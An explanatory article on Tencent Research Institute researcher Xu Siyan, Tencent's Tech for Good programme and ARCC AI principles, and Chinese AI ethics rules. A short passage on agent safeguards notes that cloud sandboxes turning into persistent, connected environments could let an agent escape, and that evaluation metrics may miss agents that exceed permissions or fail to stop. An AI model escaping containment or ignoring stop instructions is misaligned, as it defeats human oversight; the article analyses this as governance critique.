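# Xu Siyan (徐思彦) on technology ethics and AI governance at Tencent Research Institute

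## Xu Siyan's career and published record

Xu Siyan (徐思彦) is a researcher at Tencent Research Institute (腾讯研究院), which studies law, policy, industry and society. The institute is part of Tencent, the Chinese technology company that owns the messaging app WeChat and builds its own AI models. The institute's subjects include technology ethics (what harm a technology may do and who should answer for it) and AI governance (the laws, company rules and technical checks used to keep AI systems under control). The institute publishes a great deal, mostly in Chinese, but very little of it under Xu's name.

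Xu's career is hard to reconstruct because the two institute publications that credit Xu, one from July 2024 and one from around the start of 2025, give no job title, degree or starting date. The evidence that Xu is a researcher comes from the credits page of Tencent Research Institute's annual report on fifty AI keywords, which was circulating online by 7 January 2025. The page lists four people under "research team" (研究团队): Xu, Li Ruilong, Cao Shiyi and Yuan Xiaohui. They are most likely the institute's own staff, since two other collaborators are listed separately under "joint research". It is unclear when Xu joined the institute or whether Xu still works there.

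### Tencent Research Institute

Guo Kaitian, a senior Tencent executive, led the institute's formation and chairs it. According to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's profile *Mr. Kaitian GUO (Leon Guo)*, he joined Tencent in 2002 and took charge of public policy, legal affairs, information security, marketing and public relations in September 2007. He has therefore also handled the company's dealings with regulators and the public.

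Tencent Research Institute's dean is Si Xiao (司晓, also known as Jason Si), a Tencent vice president with a doctorate in law. According to *Jason 个人信息* (2026), a profile from the law faculty of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, he leads Tencent's industry analysis and policy research on the digital economy, the governance of online platforms and frontier technology. Si started Tech for Good (科技向善), a programme to promote beneficial uses of technology and prevent its misuse, which the institute says began in 2017. He also edits a magazine, *Internet Frontier* (互联网前沿), oversees an index of China's digital development, supervises graduate students at Peking and Tsinghua universities, and sits on the council of the China Law Society.

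The institute's website sorts its research into law and policy, digital society, and industrial economy. Its menu also lists special projects: Tech for Good, AI&Society, a series on applications of new digital technology, and a programme on future cities. This menu appears above notices such as Tencent Research Institute's *人机共生新框架* (2024), which announces a report on AI and sustainable development.

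Many readers never visit the website. The institute also runs a public account on WeChat, Tencent's own platform, and on its *Tech for Good* page it invites readers to follow the account for a weekly newsletter. Its AI coverage is more frequent. In the preface to the fifty-keywords report, Si describes a daily digest of ten developments, meant to take three to five minutes to read, a weekly list of fifty keywords, and a series of short explanatory videos. Over a year, this work produced a database of more than 300,000 Chinese characters, from which the team chose the report's fifty terms. The institute also holds round tables and seminars.

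The institute wrote a 2025 report on large AI models in finance with the accounting firm KPMG. The institute and the University of Hong Kong's law faculty also organised a forum on living with AI on 26 May 2026, which drew more than 300 guests, according to the faculty's *AI&S (AI & Society) Forum 2026* (2026).

Tencent's corporate website is another outlet. For Tencent's *2024年十大科技和應用趨勢* (2024), a list of ten technology trends, the institute invited scientists, engineers and scholars to make predictions on topics from smart electricity grids to electric aircraft that take off vertically. A reader could easily mistake their forecasts for the institute's own.

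Chinese websites also repost whole reports. Copies of the two publications that credit Xu are on an electronics-industry site and on the document server of the finance portal Eastmoney. The Eastmoney copy has the stamp of a report-sharing service that had it first. A reposted report usually has the publisher's name on its cover and the names of each part's writers deep inside.

### A 2014 paper under the same name

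Ten years before the first of those publications, a 徐思彦 at Tsinghua University's institute of science, technology and society co-wrote a paper on the maker movement. Makers design and build physical things for themselves, often with digital tools such as 3D printers, and share designs and workshop space. In *创客运动的起源、模式及特征* ("The origin, models and characters of the maker movement"), Xu and Li (2014) set out to trace the movement's origins, define it, and describe how its shared workshops, known as makerspaces, produce new things. The co-author, Li Zhengfeng (李正风), worked at a centre on science and society that Tsinghua ran with the academic divisions of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The journal *Studies in Science of Science* (科学学研究) received the manuscript on 30 June 2014 and published it on 15 December, in a special group of articles on innovation ecosystems and social networks.

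The authors reviewed the existing literature, reconstructed the movement's history, and did participant observation, in which a researcher joins an activity to study it from the inside. They start from the premise that technology and society develop together and so keep producing new ways to organise innovation. They argue that as information technology merged with production technology, the old boundaries around manufacturing and innovation shifted, and makers moved into the space this opened.

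Xu and Li conclude that the movement grows out of an expanding worldwide network of makerspaces and is characterized by open-source sharing and innovation by ordinary people. They even call it a booster that helps the digital world overturn the physical one. They see it as fundamentally a new trend towards public participation in innovation.

The paper describes its analysis as preliminary, and its methods suit some of its claims better than others. Observing a makerspace can show how members share designs and learn from each other, but not how many people outside such places take part in innovation. Judging whether makers were changing manufacturing would require figures on firms and products.

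The Xu Siyan named on the paper may not be the Tencent researcher. The paper gives only a Tsinghua affiliation, the institute's credits don't mention education, and no biography has been found that connects the two. A scholar of technology and society would be a natural hire for an institute with a "digital society" programme, but that and a shared name don't prove that they are one person. It would therefore be wrong to treat the paper's focus on public participation as an early form of Xu's views on AI.

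### The signed work

A signed work here is one that names Xu Siyan as author, co-author, speaker or team member. Three known works meet this definition, including the Tsinghua paper.

| Date | Work | Publisher or outlet | Xu's part | Co-authors or team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2014 (identity unconfirmed) | "创客运动的起源、模式及特征" | *Studies in Science of Science*, vol. 32, no. 12, pp. 1789–1796 | First author | Li Zhengfeng |
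| July 2024 | "推理分析：LLM带来推理能力跃迁，推动智力即服务" ("Reasoning and analysis: LLMs bring a leap in reasoning ability and drive intelligence as a service") | Chapter on the second trend in a report on ten trends in large AI models, pp. 15–17 | Sole author of the chapter | None for the chapter |
| By January 2025 | Annual report on fifty AI keywords | Tencent Research Institute | Member of the research team | Li Ruilong, Cao Shiyi, Yuan Xiaohui |

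The 2024 chapter is the only one of these works that the institute published and Xu wrote alone. The "LLMs" in its title are large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text. The chapter takes up three pages of the institute's report *走进“机器外脑”时代* (roughly, "Entering the era of the machine as external brain"). The institute issued the report with Shanghai Jiao Tong University and three Tencent units: an AI laboratory, the AI arm of its cloud business and an executive-education programme. The report's general credits also list Xu, possibly as one of its lead planners (主编策划).

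None of the three titles is about ethics or regulation, which seriously limits what a reader can learn from them about Xu's views on either. This is also why it matters who wrote what.

### Signed work and institute work

Tencent Research Institute has settled positions on many questions of AI ethics, but its unsigned publications are weak evidence that Xu shares them. Even within the institute's 2024 report, different people wrote different chapters. Liu Moxian wrote the one on computing power, Chen Chuyi and Wang Peng the one on creative work, and Bai Huitian the one on AI companions. Bai also wrote the passage on privacy, biased algorithms and psychological dependence that a reader looking for ethics would soon find. It can fairly be quoted as the institute's view, but not as Xu's.

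Cao Jianfeng, a senior research fellow at the institute, specializes in AI ethics and governance, platform regulation and data protection, according to the World Economic Forum's *Jeff Jianfeng Cao*. Cao also contributed to the 2024 report. If an institute text on AI ethics is unsigned, Cao is more likely than Xu to have drafted it, but that is only a guess.

Xu's team credit on the fifty-keywords report shows that Xu worked on it, but not that any given line is Xu's opinion. The report consists of short cards, one per term, without bylines. According to Si's preface, researchers wrote the prompts and made the value judgements for one half of each card, while an AI system produced the definition, the diagram and a closing phrase. The other half draws on the team's round tables and research, with AI helping to arrange the material into chains of reasoning. The card on simulated societies lists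 bias and ethics among the things developers have to consider, but that sentence could have come from any of four researchers, a guest at a round table or a language model.

Xu's byline is a good reason to attribute the chapter's claims to Xu, but it is weak evidence that Xu came up with them. Si's preface to the 2024 report and the summary at the head of Xu's chapter share several sentences almost word for word. Both say that language models have greatly extended what machines can know and reason about, and both omit the same character from the Chinese word for "unprecedented" (所未有 instead of the standard 前所未有). One text must have drawn on the other, or both on a common draft. Most likely, whoever prepared the preface summarised the chapters, but nothing in the report settles this. The phrase "super producer" (超级生产者), for a person who gets far more done with AI's help, also appears in Si's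 preface, Xu's chapter and the chapter by Chen and Wang, so it seems to be a term the institute shares.

### What an employer's interest does to the evidence

Tencent has a direct stake in how governments regulate AI, and it has argued its side in public. MIT Technology Review's *The owner of WeChat thinks deepfakes could actually be good* describes a Tencent white paper on the company's plans for AI. In the paper, Tencent defended deepfakes, which are AI-made images, video or audio that imitate real people. It called the technology "highly creative and groundbreaking" and urged regulators to "be prudent" to avoid losing its benefits.

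The institute's own research can also be close to promotion. *大模型发展趋势及腾讯公司自主创新实践* (Si, 2024), an article in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Bulletin*, surveys trends in large models and uses Tencent's own model, Hunyuan, as its main example. The abstract credits the company with breakthroughs. Si signs as a member of the institute, which makes the affiliation clear, but the article is still a Tencent vice president's account of Tencent's achievements.

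Outside scholars Li and Zhang (2025), in *Technology for Good?*, used documents and expert interviews to study Tencent's social-responsibility work, including a reorganisation of the company around it. They treat that work as an adaptation to increasingly strict Chinese regulation, and their subtitle calls the company an "institutional chameleon". If they are right, Tencent's public talk of responsibility is partly a response to pressure, but that doesn't show whether any one employee is sincere. Many people who care about the ethics of technology might take a job at an institute like Tencent's because the company has to listen to them.

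An argument can be right even if Tencent pays the person making it. Anyone can check the reasoning, and an employee may know things that outsiders don't, such as which safeguards engineers can actually build. But employment affects how much a statement reveals about the person who made it. Staff who publish through their employer choose their subjects with the employer in mind, and editors can soften or drop what would embarrass it. If Xu favoured light regulation in an institute report, that would be weak evidence of personal conviction, because the company would have welcomed the view from anyone. If Xu called for a rule that would cost Tencent money, that would be much stronger evidence. Silence on a sensitive subject would be very weak evidence, since it could have many causes.

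The same caution applies to writing that never mentions regulation. Xu's 2024 chapter is about AI reasoning sold as a cloud service, and Tencent's cloud business, which sells AI services, helped produce the report. Wu Yunsheng, a vice president of that business, introduces three of its new products in a preface. Xu may well have reached the chapter's forecasts independently, but they would also be useful to Tencent's sales staff.

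## Tech for Good and AI ethics principles, 2017 to 2022

No signed work by Xu is known from 2017 to 2022. In those years Tencent Research Institute built up its Tech for Good programme, and Tencent adopted four principles for AI. Xu may have worked on either, or may not have joined the institute yet. The institute's English research list has two pieces on AI ethics from April 2020, one about fairness and one about rules against "rogue AI", but both are listed only under the account name TRI-EN. The recorded views from this period come mostly from senior people, above all the institute's dean, Si Xiao.

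### Tech for Good

The two aims of Tech for Good, sharing the benefits of technology and preventing its misuse, can conflict. Cheap, accurate face recognition gives more people a useful tool, and some of them will use it to track others.

Tencent Research Institute's page on the programme quotes Tony Zhang (Zhang Zhidong), a co-founder of Tencent, who called Tech for Good a "product ability". He seems to have meant that designers should build it into what they make, and that a company can't meet this responsibility through charity alone. The programme works mainly by persuasion. It holds an annual forum and talks with influential people, surveys users, studies how technology affects society, writes case studies and gives a prize, the WeInnovate Award. None of these activities would let the institute stop Tencent from launching a product, even if it learned from a survey that the product harms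 people.

Tencent Research Institute's interview with Margarita Quihuis, a behaviour designer who works on Stanford University's Peace Innovation project, gives an idea of the arguments it wanted to spread. She said that technology can persuade people much as another person can, and that inspiring leaders and cult leaders use the same persuasive skills, so designers have to look for harm early. As an example, she said that the four men who designed Twitter didn't face the harassment that women do, and that a team with female engineers would probably have built in ways to detect it. She wanted products to measure their own effects from the start, because with cigarettes people had waited about thirty years for the cancers to appear.

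When the institute asked why internet giants would practise Tech for Good, Quihuis first named outside pressure from antitrust rules and from governments that would force platforms to become safer. She expected younger founders to act more from conviction. She also thought ethics should begin with the world people want to live in, since a list of prohibitions gives engineers nothing to build. This is reasonable as design advice, but it also suits companies, because outsiders can usually tell when a company has broken a prohibition but may be unable to prove, even after years, that it has fallen short of a goal like "a better world".

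Tencent made Tech for Good part of its mission and vision in 2019. In his preface to the company's responsibility report for that year, Ma Huateng (Pony Ma), its chairman and chief executive, recalled the change and described the Covid-19 pandemic as a live drill for it. He cited a relief fund of 1.5 billion yuan and an international one of $100 million, both of which fall under the programme's first aim. The report's chapters on children's healthy growth online and on network security are closer to the second.

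On 19 April 2021 Tencent went further and made "sustainable social value" part of the company's foundation, beside its consumer and industrial internet businesses. It called this the primary goal of its development. Nine days earlier, Chinese regulators had fined its rival Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market dominance. The timing fits Li and Zhang's view that Tencent's social-responsibility work is an adaptation to stricter regulation, though Tencent must have been preparing a strategy of this size for longer than nine days.

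Si (2021) made a more academic case for the programme in an article on digital social innovation, which means using digital tools to tackle social problems. He acknowledged that digital technology also creates such problems, citing the digital divide and data privacy. He traced social innovation to the management theorist Peter Drucker, who he said proposed it in 1959 because governments and ordinary business could not solve complex social problems alone. On this view, technology companies have a large part to play in solving public problems, including some that their own industry caused.

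Tencent still used the slogan in its *腾讯可持续社会价值报告 2025* (2025), a report on its social-value work, which presents "AI for good" as the inevitable extension of Tech for Good.

### The four ARCC principles

Ma proposed in 2018 that AI should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. Si chose the English words so that their initials, ARCC, would sound like "ark". He said an "ethical ark" should protect the healthy development of AI, just as Noah's Ark preserved human civilisation. Tencent Research Institute lists several requirements under each principle but sets no thresholds or penalties.

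Under the principle "available", developers should give as many people as possible access to AI, respect human dignity and cultural diversity, and use AI to enhance people's abilities. The institute also includes fairness under this principle, calling for data that is accurate, up to date, complete, relevant, unbiased and representative, and for technical measures to find and remove bias. It suggests algorithm audits, impact assessments and ethics boards as checks.

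In a speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2020, which Tencent Research Institute (2020) published in full, Si described products that can be used to test these requirements. One was software that helped doctors diagnose Covid-19 from lung images. Si said it could read an X-ray in as little as two seconds but gave no error rates. To meet the first principle, the developers would have to show that the software works equally well for different groups of patients and that poorly funded hospitals can get it.

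"Reliable" means that AI should withstand cyberattacks, be rigorously tested and protect privacy by design, with engineers planning for it from the start. The institute also asks for "digital security, physical security, and political security" without explaining the last term. Miles Brundage and colleagues used the same three headings in their 2018 report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, where "political security" covers threats such as AI-aided surveillance and propaganda. In Chinese official usage the term means, above all, protecting Communist Party rule, which would place very different requirements on a messaging app.

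The "comprehensible" principle addresses the black-box problem, in which even an AI system's developers may be unable to explain why it produced a given result. The institute prefers explanations of particular decisions to full technical disclosure. Under what it calls differential transparency, regulators and ordinary users would receive different information, and the amount disclosed would depend partly on the company's intellectual property. The institute also says that users should learn a system's purpose, limits and effects and be able to challenge its decisions, and that people harmed by AI should get relief. In January 2022 Tencent followed this up with a report on opening the black box, which *腾讯发布国内首份可解释 AI 报告* (Tencent Research Institute, 2022) announced as China's first on explainable AI.

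The "controllable" principle requires effective human control and benefits that substantially outweigh the risks. Developers should also define the limits of AI's use. The institute applies a precautionary principle to future systems that match or exceed human abilities in all areas, and says these systems must serve humanity's interests. It doesn't say who would decide where the limits lie or whether a benefit is large enough.

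Another product, which Si's speech presented as an example of good urban governance, raises nearly all of these issues. During the pandemic, Tencent's image and face recognition laboratory, Youtu, supplied residential communities with a system that detected people who weren't wearing masks and registered outside cars by their number plates. It also flagged plates from Hubei, the province where the outbreak began. A plate doesn't reliably show where a driver has been, so the system had a whitelist for Hubei cars that had not been there recently. The whitelist is a real but rough fairness measure. The ARCC principles would also require the community to tell drivers why the system had flagged them and let them contest it, but Si didn't mention either requirement.

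Tencent had the means to apply its principles widely. According to Tencent Research Institute's 2020 slides, *Tencent AI and ethics*, the company used AI in its games, social and content businesses, and its main AI laboratory had 70 research scientists and 300 engineers. The institute and that laboratory published a report on technology ethics in July 2019, *智能时代的技术伦理观* ("A view of technology ethics for the intelligent age"). The report placed the four principles within a larger scheme of trust in technology, individual happiness and a sustainable society. Individual happiness covered digital well-being, including the concern that people may become too dependent on their devices. It is not known whether Xu contributed to the report.

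### The government's eight principles

In June 2019 an expert committee under China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued eight principles for responsible AI: harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusiveness and sharing, respect for privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and agile governance. Agile governance means adjusting rules quickly as the technology and its risks change. The committee's list overlaps heavily with Tencent's.

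| Subject | Tencent's ARCC principles | Government committee's principles (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Representative data, audits and impact assessments | Remove bias at every stage, from data collection to use |
| Privacy | Privacy by design; users' right to know | Rights to know and to choose; a way to withdraw consent |
| Explanation | Explanations suited to each audience, with regard for intellectual property | Greater transparency and explainability |
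| Responsibility | Challenges to decisions; relief for people harmed | Clear duties for developers, users and others; accountability |
| Market power | No provision | Avoid monopolies over data and platforms |
| Advanced AI | Precautionary principle | Research into the risks of more advanced AI |

The row on market power matters most for Tencent because WeChat is one of China's largest platforms, and a principle against data monopolies could cost the company a good deal. Tencent's text mentions inclusive development and avoiding a "technology gap", but not competition. But Tencent's list is the more specific of the two on explanation and redress, so a user with a complaint would find more in it to rely on.

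By 2020 Tencent was using the committee's vocabulary. Tencent Research Institute's dean launched that year's white paper on AI with his July speech. In his preface to the paper, Si called for governance at several levels and for "agile" methods that could keep up with AI's rapid development.

### Company researchers in the policy community

Company researchers and officials would likely share vocabulary like this if they worked together. In *China's Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2022), Guangyu Qiao-Franco and Zhu Rongsheng found that the people who shape Chinese policy form a fairly stable group from government, universities and private companies, and develop common views by working on the same problems. They call this group a "community of practice". Government actors cultivate and lead it, so companies take part largely on the state's terms.

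The institute's staff take part in this community in several ways. Cao Jianfeng, its specialist in AI ethics, belongs to the ethics and governance committee of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, according to the World Economic Forum, and holds research or teaching posts at several universities. Xu is not known to hold a comparable post. Si's 2021 article first appeared in a magazine that officials were likely to read, run by the Development Research Center of the State Council, China's cabinet.

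It is difficult to say how much influence a committee seat gives Tencent, because holding one doesn't show that anyone took the member's advice. Company researchers can tell officials which safeguards engineers are able to build, which should lead to better rules. They also learn early what regulators are planning. But researchers who need the government's invitation to keep their seats have a reason to avoid criticising it.

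The community's academic members can also sound close to the official position. Zhu and Chen (2022), in *Building “AI for Good” Community with Shared Future*, described China as a responsible power whose regulation of technology is "people-centered", and pointed to its part in UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the G20's AI principles. This is decent evidence that China accepts the wording of international principles, but it doesn't show much about what happens when those principles conflict with what the government or a large company wants.

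### Principles and incentives

In *Lofty Principles, Conflicting Incentives* (2021), Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a think tank in Berlin, mainly criticised Chinese AI principles for conflicting with the interests of those who are supposed to carry them out. A company earns more if it collects more data and launches products sooner. The state wants rapid growth in AI and also uses the technology for surveillance, so it is both the regulator and a customer.

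Tencent's 2020 white paper gives the commercial half of this criticism some support. MIT Technology Review reported that Tencent defended deepfakes in the paper and asked regulators to be prudent. According to the table of contents, the chapter on new business uses of AI includes a section that presents the same technology, under the more neutral name "deep synthesis", as a source of momentum for digital content. The chapter on governance comes last, and its three sections all begin on the same page. In one of them, Tencent advises lawmakers to consider international competition and a technology's economic and social value, and to encourage trials first. There are good arguments for trying a technology before regulating it, but Tencent would have had a commercial reason to make them regardless of their merit.

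Neither Xu nor the institute is known to have answered Arcesati directly. The institute came closest in its account of ARCC, where it wrote that "ethics is just the beginning". It argued that trust in AI needs rules ranging from social conventions and self-regulation, through mandatory standards and regulations, to criminal and international law. This concedes much of Arcesati's argument, since it implies that company principles are not enough.

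Another possible reply, which Quihuis offered in her interview, is that ethics can be profitable. Apple had made privacy a selling point and won customers' loyalty with it. She acknowledged that this makes privacy something of a luxury. Her example also depends on customers who can compare products and switch. People in China can't easily leave WeChat if their friends, employers and shops all use it, and a driver whose number plate is read by a Youtu camera isn't a customer.

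The state's incentives are harder for Tencent to address. The institute lists freedom of expression and information among the rights that AI should respect. But Chinese law requires WeChat to remove banned content, so Tencent could not fully respect those freedoms even if everyone at the company wanted to.

The state can also require companies by law to do things that are voluntary under their own principles. The institute had listed "user choice" and "user control" among the ways to make AI comprehensible. Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect on 1 March 2022 required online services to give users an easy way to switch off personalised recommendations.

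## AI governance and AI's social effects, 2023 to 2026

Xu's only known signed works since generative AI came into wide use are the July 2024 chapter on AI reasoning and the annual report on fifty AI keywords. Neither sets out a position on regulation. The keywords report briefly discusses privacy, testing and human supervision, and covers work and everyday life at more length, but its claims are the team's and not Xu's alone.

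Tencent Research Institute had already taken up AI's social effects by then. On 7 July 2023 it published a report on ten trends in large AI models with Tongji University and Tencent's cloud business. Wang (2023) quoted Si in a China Daily news story, *Tencent report discusses impact of AI*. Si said AI's rapid progress was causing worry now that it could also do creative work, and he wanted people to rethink its impact. Xu has no known credit on the trends report.

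### Reasoning as a service

Xu's 2024 chapter predicted that customers would rent AI reasoning much as they rent storage or computing power.

The explanation for the leap in reasoning behind this forecast had changed by January 2025. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In the keywords report, the Tencent Research Institute team credited better reasoning to longer thinking time and to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results. It also expected computing power to move from training models to running them.

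This makes Xu's business forecast more plausible, because a company can charge more for an answer that takes more thought. It also complicates safety testing, because if a model becomes more capable when it thinks for longer, a regulator who tests it with a short thinking time may underestimate what it can do for a customer who pays for more.

### Safeguards for AI agents

Most of the governance problems in the keywords report concern agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. An agent can operate a phone by reading the screen and pressing buttons as a person would. The team thought screen reading might become basic infrastructure for AI on personal devices, but warned that it could create new privacy and data security problems. They didn't say which, but an obvious one is that an agent reading someone's chats also reads messages from friends who never agreed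 to it.

Tencent has its own reasons to worry about such agents. The team predicted that platforms would compete over what their agents can do, and a rival's agent that operates WeChat could come between Tencent and its users. In December 2025 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released a preview of a phone assistant that worked across apps. WeChat logged some users of the assistant out, and ByteDance then switched off the assistant's control of WeChat. Tencent said its existing security checks may have been responsible. Outsiders can't easily tell whether such a block protects people's messages or Tencent's market position, and it may well protect both.

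The team hoped to protect privacy through "privacy computing" (隐私计算), in which computers work together on data that stays encrypted. The cloud would supply the computing power and the user would keep control. The team preferred this to companies' earlier practice of keeping sensitive data on separate machines, which it called expensive, inefficient and awkward for users.

This is harder than the report suggests. Computing directly on encrypted data is possible but usually far too slow for a large AI model. The team cited Apple as an example of a tightly controlled approach to privacy, yet Apple's cloud system for AI requests decrypts a user's data inside specially secured servers. Users therefore have to trust Apple's hardware and the outside researchers who inspect its software. Encryption also can't determine whether an agent should have access to the data.

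Keeping data on the phone would avoid some of these problems, but the team thought this would never be enough. It predicted that cloud models would always be about ten times ahead of models on devices, and that the gap would widen. It thought sensitive data should stay on the device and general data should go to the cloud. The forecast suits Tencent's cloud business, but there is a good technical case for it, since a data centre can run much larger models than a phone. Still, many everyday tasks don't need the best model, so a phone could be good enough for them however far ahead the cloud is.

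The most concrete safety measure in the report is the cloud sandbox, an isolated environment in which an agent can run code without damaging other systems. A sandbox limits the resources an agent can use, monitors its behaviour and lets developers undo errors. But the team expected sandboxes to move from "controlled execution" to "autonomous collaboration", changing from places for checking code into places where agents run continuously, learn and work with other agents. This shift would make sandboxes harder to use as barriers, because useful agents need connections to the outside world and each connection could let an agent escape.

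The team's account of how to test agents has a more serious gap. The team listed accuracy, response time, reliability, completion rate, error rate and cost, and saw growing interest in user satisfaction and business value. All of these measures could miss an agent that does something harmful competently. An agent that helps a fraudster write convincing messages could score well on all of them, including user satisfaction. Developers would also need to test whether agents refuse dangerous requests, stay within their permissions and stop when told to.

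### Ethics review

China's rules on ethics review fill part of this gap. Under measures in force since 1 December 2023, a company working on AI must set up an ethics committee if its research involves ethically sensitive areas. The committee needs at least seven members, including someone from outside the company and experts in the technology, ethics and law. It examines how a project handles data and whether its algorithms are fair, transparent, reliable and controllable.

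Outside experts must also review three kinds of AI project:

- systems that join people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes
- highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk

A project can skip this outside review if other government approval or supervision already covers its ethics. China has a separate registration system for many algorithms that can influence public opinion, so the exemption could matter a great deal to a company like Tencent.

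Any committee would find it difficult to assess some of the agents in the keywords report. The team described systems that keep learning from experience after release and wanted evaluators to judge their potential to improve. A committee that approves such an agent may be responsible for a rather different one six months later. The 2023 measures partly address this with follow-up reviews, generally at least once a year, or every six months for projects that need outside experts.

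In August 2025 China's industry ministry published more specific draft measures for AI ethics, which would let a company hand a review to a specialised ethics service centre. This would help small companies, which may not have seven suitable people. It could also make reviews more independent, though a centre that depends on companies for its work has a reason to be lenient with them.

Ethics review adds some of the procedure missing from the principles Tencent adopted in 2018, because someone has to examine a particular project and reach a decision. But the company still appoints its own committee, and the public usually can't see what the committee rejected or changed. If a committee has never stopped a product, it is therefore hard for outsiders to tell whether the engineers did excellent work or the review is a formality.

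### Work

Even if AI makes individuals more productive, as with the "super producers" of Xu's 2024 chapter, the effect on jobs depends on demand. If each designer can produce three times as many images, the industry needs a third fewer designers when clients want twice as many images, and a third more when they want four times as many.

The Tencent Research Institute team was inconsistent on whether AI would help workers or replace them. It wrote that AI in programming was changing from a tool that replaces people into a partner that empowers them, but it described agents as progressing from assisting people to partial and then full automation. Both could be true of different jobs, or of the same job at different times, but the team didn't say which jobs it had in mind.

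The same conflict appears within the software card. In the definition, AI independently completes the whole process of making software, from understanding what the customer wants to running the finished product. But according to the observations beneath it, developers still have to check the code's quality. This may be because an AI system wrote the definitions but not the observations. The researchers' observations described AI coding at the end of 2024 more accurately than the definition did. Coding agents have since improved a great deal, so the observations are now much less useful for predicting how many programmers companies will need.

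The team was more cautious about physical work. It thought that hardware held robots back more than software did, and that a robot that performs well in a demonstration may still be useless in a workplace. Real surroundings vary in far more ways than simulated ones, but large-scale training in the physical world is impractical and, early on, dangerous. Training data for robots is also scarce, whereas language models could start with the enormous amount of text already online. The team described a vicious circle in which three-dimensional data is little used because it is expensive, attracts little investment because it is little used, and stays scarce because investment is low.

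These are good reasons to expect AI to replace office work sooner than plumbing or nursing, but the gap could close faster than the team's list of obstacles suggests. The report put Boston Dynamics' hydraulic Atlas robot at $2 million, Tesla's Optimus at $60,000 (three times Tesla's target), and a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree at 99,000 yuan (about $14,000). The team expected Chinese suppliers to bring costs down as they had for electric cars. In July 2025 Unitree announced a smaller humanoid for 39,900 yuan. The price forecast has done well, but robots will not replace many workers until they can also do useful jobs reliably.

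The team also suggested that surgical robots and partly humanoid machines for elderly care might be better starting points than humanoids. It recommended training robots in video games, which have realistic physics and let a robot fail safely. The recommendation makes technical sense, though Tencent, as one of the world's largest games companies, also has a commercial interest in promoting games.

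The team's evidence on medicine was weaker. It expected AI that interprets medical images to succeed commercially before AI that generates images, and cited work on diagnosis by Google and academic researchers. But it also treated approval from experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Ng, both computer scientists, as a sign that the technology was reliable. Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals kept hiring radiologists, even as AI became very good at reading some kinds of scan. AI's skill at that one task was a poor basis for predicting the future of the job, since radiologists also talk to other doctors, perform procedures and take responsibility for the result.

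The report's section on AI video raises the separate question of who benefits when workers help to improve the technology. AI companies recruit artists to show off their products, and the team noted that the artists also give professional feedback and supply material for training better models. The team called this "co-creation" but did not discuss what the artists should earn from models that may later compete with them, or whether they can withdraw their work.

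China's employment statistics can't yet show how far AI has changed the job market. Unemployment among people aged 16 to 24 in Chinese cities reached a record 21.3% in June 2023, but Baidu didn't open its chatbot, one of China's first, to the general public until the end of August. Weak growth and a record number of graduates explain that peak much better. The statistics bureau then stopped publishing the figure for several months and excluded students when it resumed, which makes comparisons over time difficult. A better test would compare hiring in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks with hiring in similar occupations where it can't. Even then, a fall in job advertisements for translators, for example, could mean that employers had adopted AI, that exports were down, or that employers wrongly expected to need fewer translators.

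By 2026 the institute was giving employment more prominence. That May's forum on living with AI mainly covered individual experience, changes in organisations and the reshaping of employment, according to the HKU Faculty of Law. Si and Christopher Yoo, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, gave keynotes on how technology was changing the workplace. Xu is not known to have been involved in the forum.

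### Information and everyday life

The keywords team wrote in a card on virtual worlds that AI was turning a scarcity of content into a scarcity of attention. Once anyone can produce a video with a written instruction, it is harder to get people to watch one than to make one. The team mostly treated this as an opportunity, since more people could become creators. But scarce attention also gives more power to the platforms that decide what people see, including WeChat, and rewards whatever is eye-catching, including convincing fakes. Since 1 September 2025, Chinese rules have required online services to label AI-generated content. Viewers can't judge from a label whether a video's message is true, and people who want to deceive them will try to remove it.

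The team took a more careful view of simulated societies, in which AI agents with memories and personalities imitate groups of people. Social scientists can ask these agents questions that would be slow or expensive to ask real people. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built agents from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The agents predicted participants' answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. The team raised concerns about bias, accuracy and privacy, and said the question was shifting from whether the technology works to whether it suits society. Privacy is a particular difficulty because an agent that imitates someone well could reveal opinions that person never chose to share. A company or government could also use such agents to find out which messages would persuade people before sending them.

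In the report, the team treated AI's effect on personal relationships mainly as a matter of product design. It expected people's dealings with AI to progress from practical help to emotional connection, and then to creating things of value together. It described emotional responses, a choice of voices and memory as improvements to voice assistants, which they probably are for most users. But the same features can make a lonely person more dependent on a product, and a company that earns more when people talk to its chatbot for longer has little reason to discourage that dependence.

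Lu Shiyu, another researcher at the institute, has worked on this problem more directly. In tech360.tv's *Tencent Seeks AI Collaboration to Enhance Support for Vulnerable Users*, Lu proposes that AI developers use specialised data sets to improve how chatbots treat elderly people and "left-behind children", whose parents have moved away for work. Both groups increasingly turn to chatbots for emotional support and help with their health. The institute is seeking major AI developers as partners.

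Better data could make a real difference here. A chatbot trained mostly on conversations with young city dwellers may not recognise that an old man's complaint of tiredness points to a heart problem, or that a child who says everything is fine is struggling. But a warmer, more skilful chatbot may also be harder to stop using, and better data doesn't settle how much children should depend on one emotionally. In December 2025 China's internet regulator proposed rules for AI that imitates human personalities. The draft would require services to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and to get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to minors. Consent may be weak protection for left-behind children, whose parents are far away and may be glad that the child has someone to talk to.
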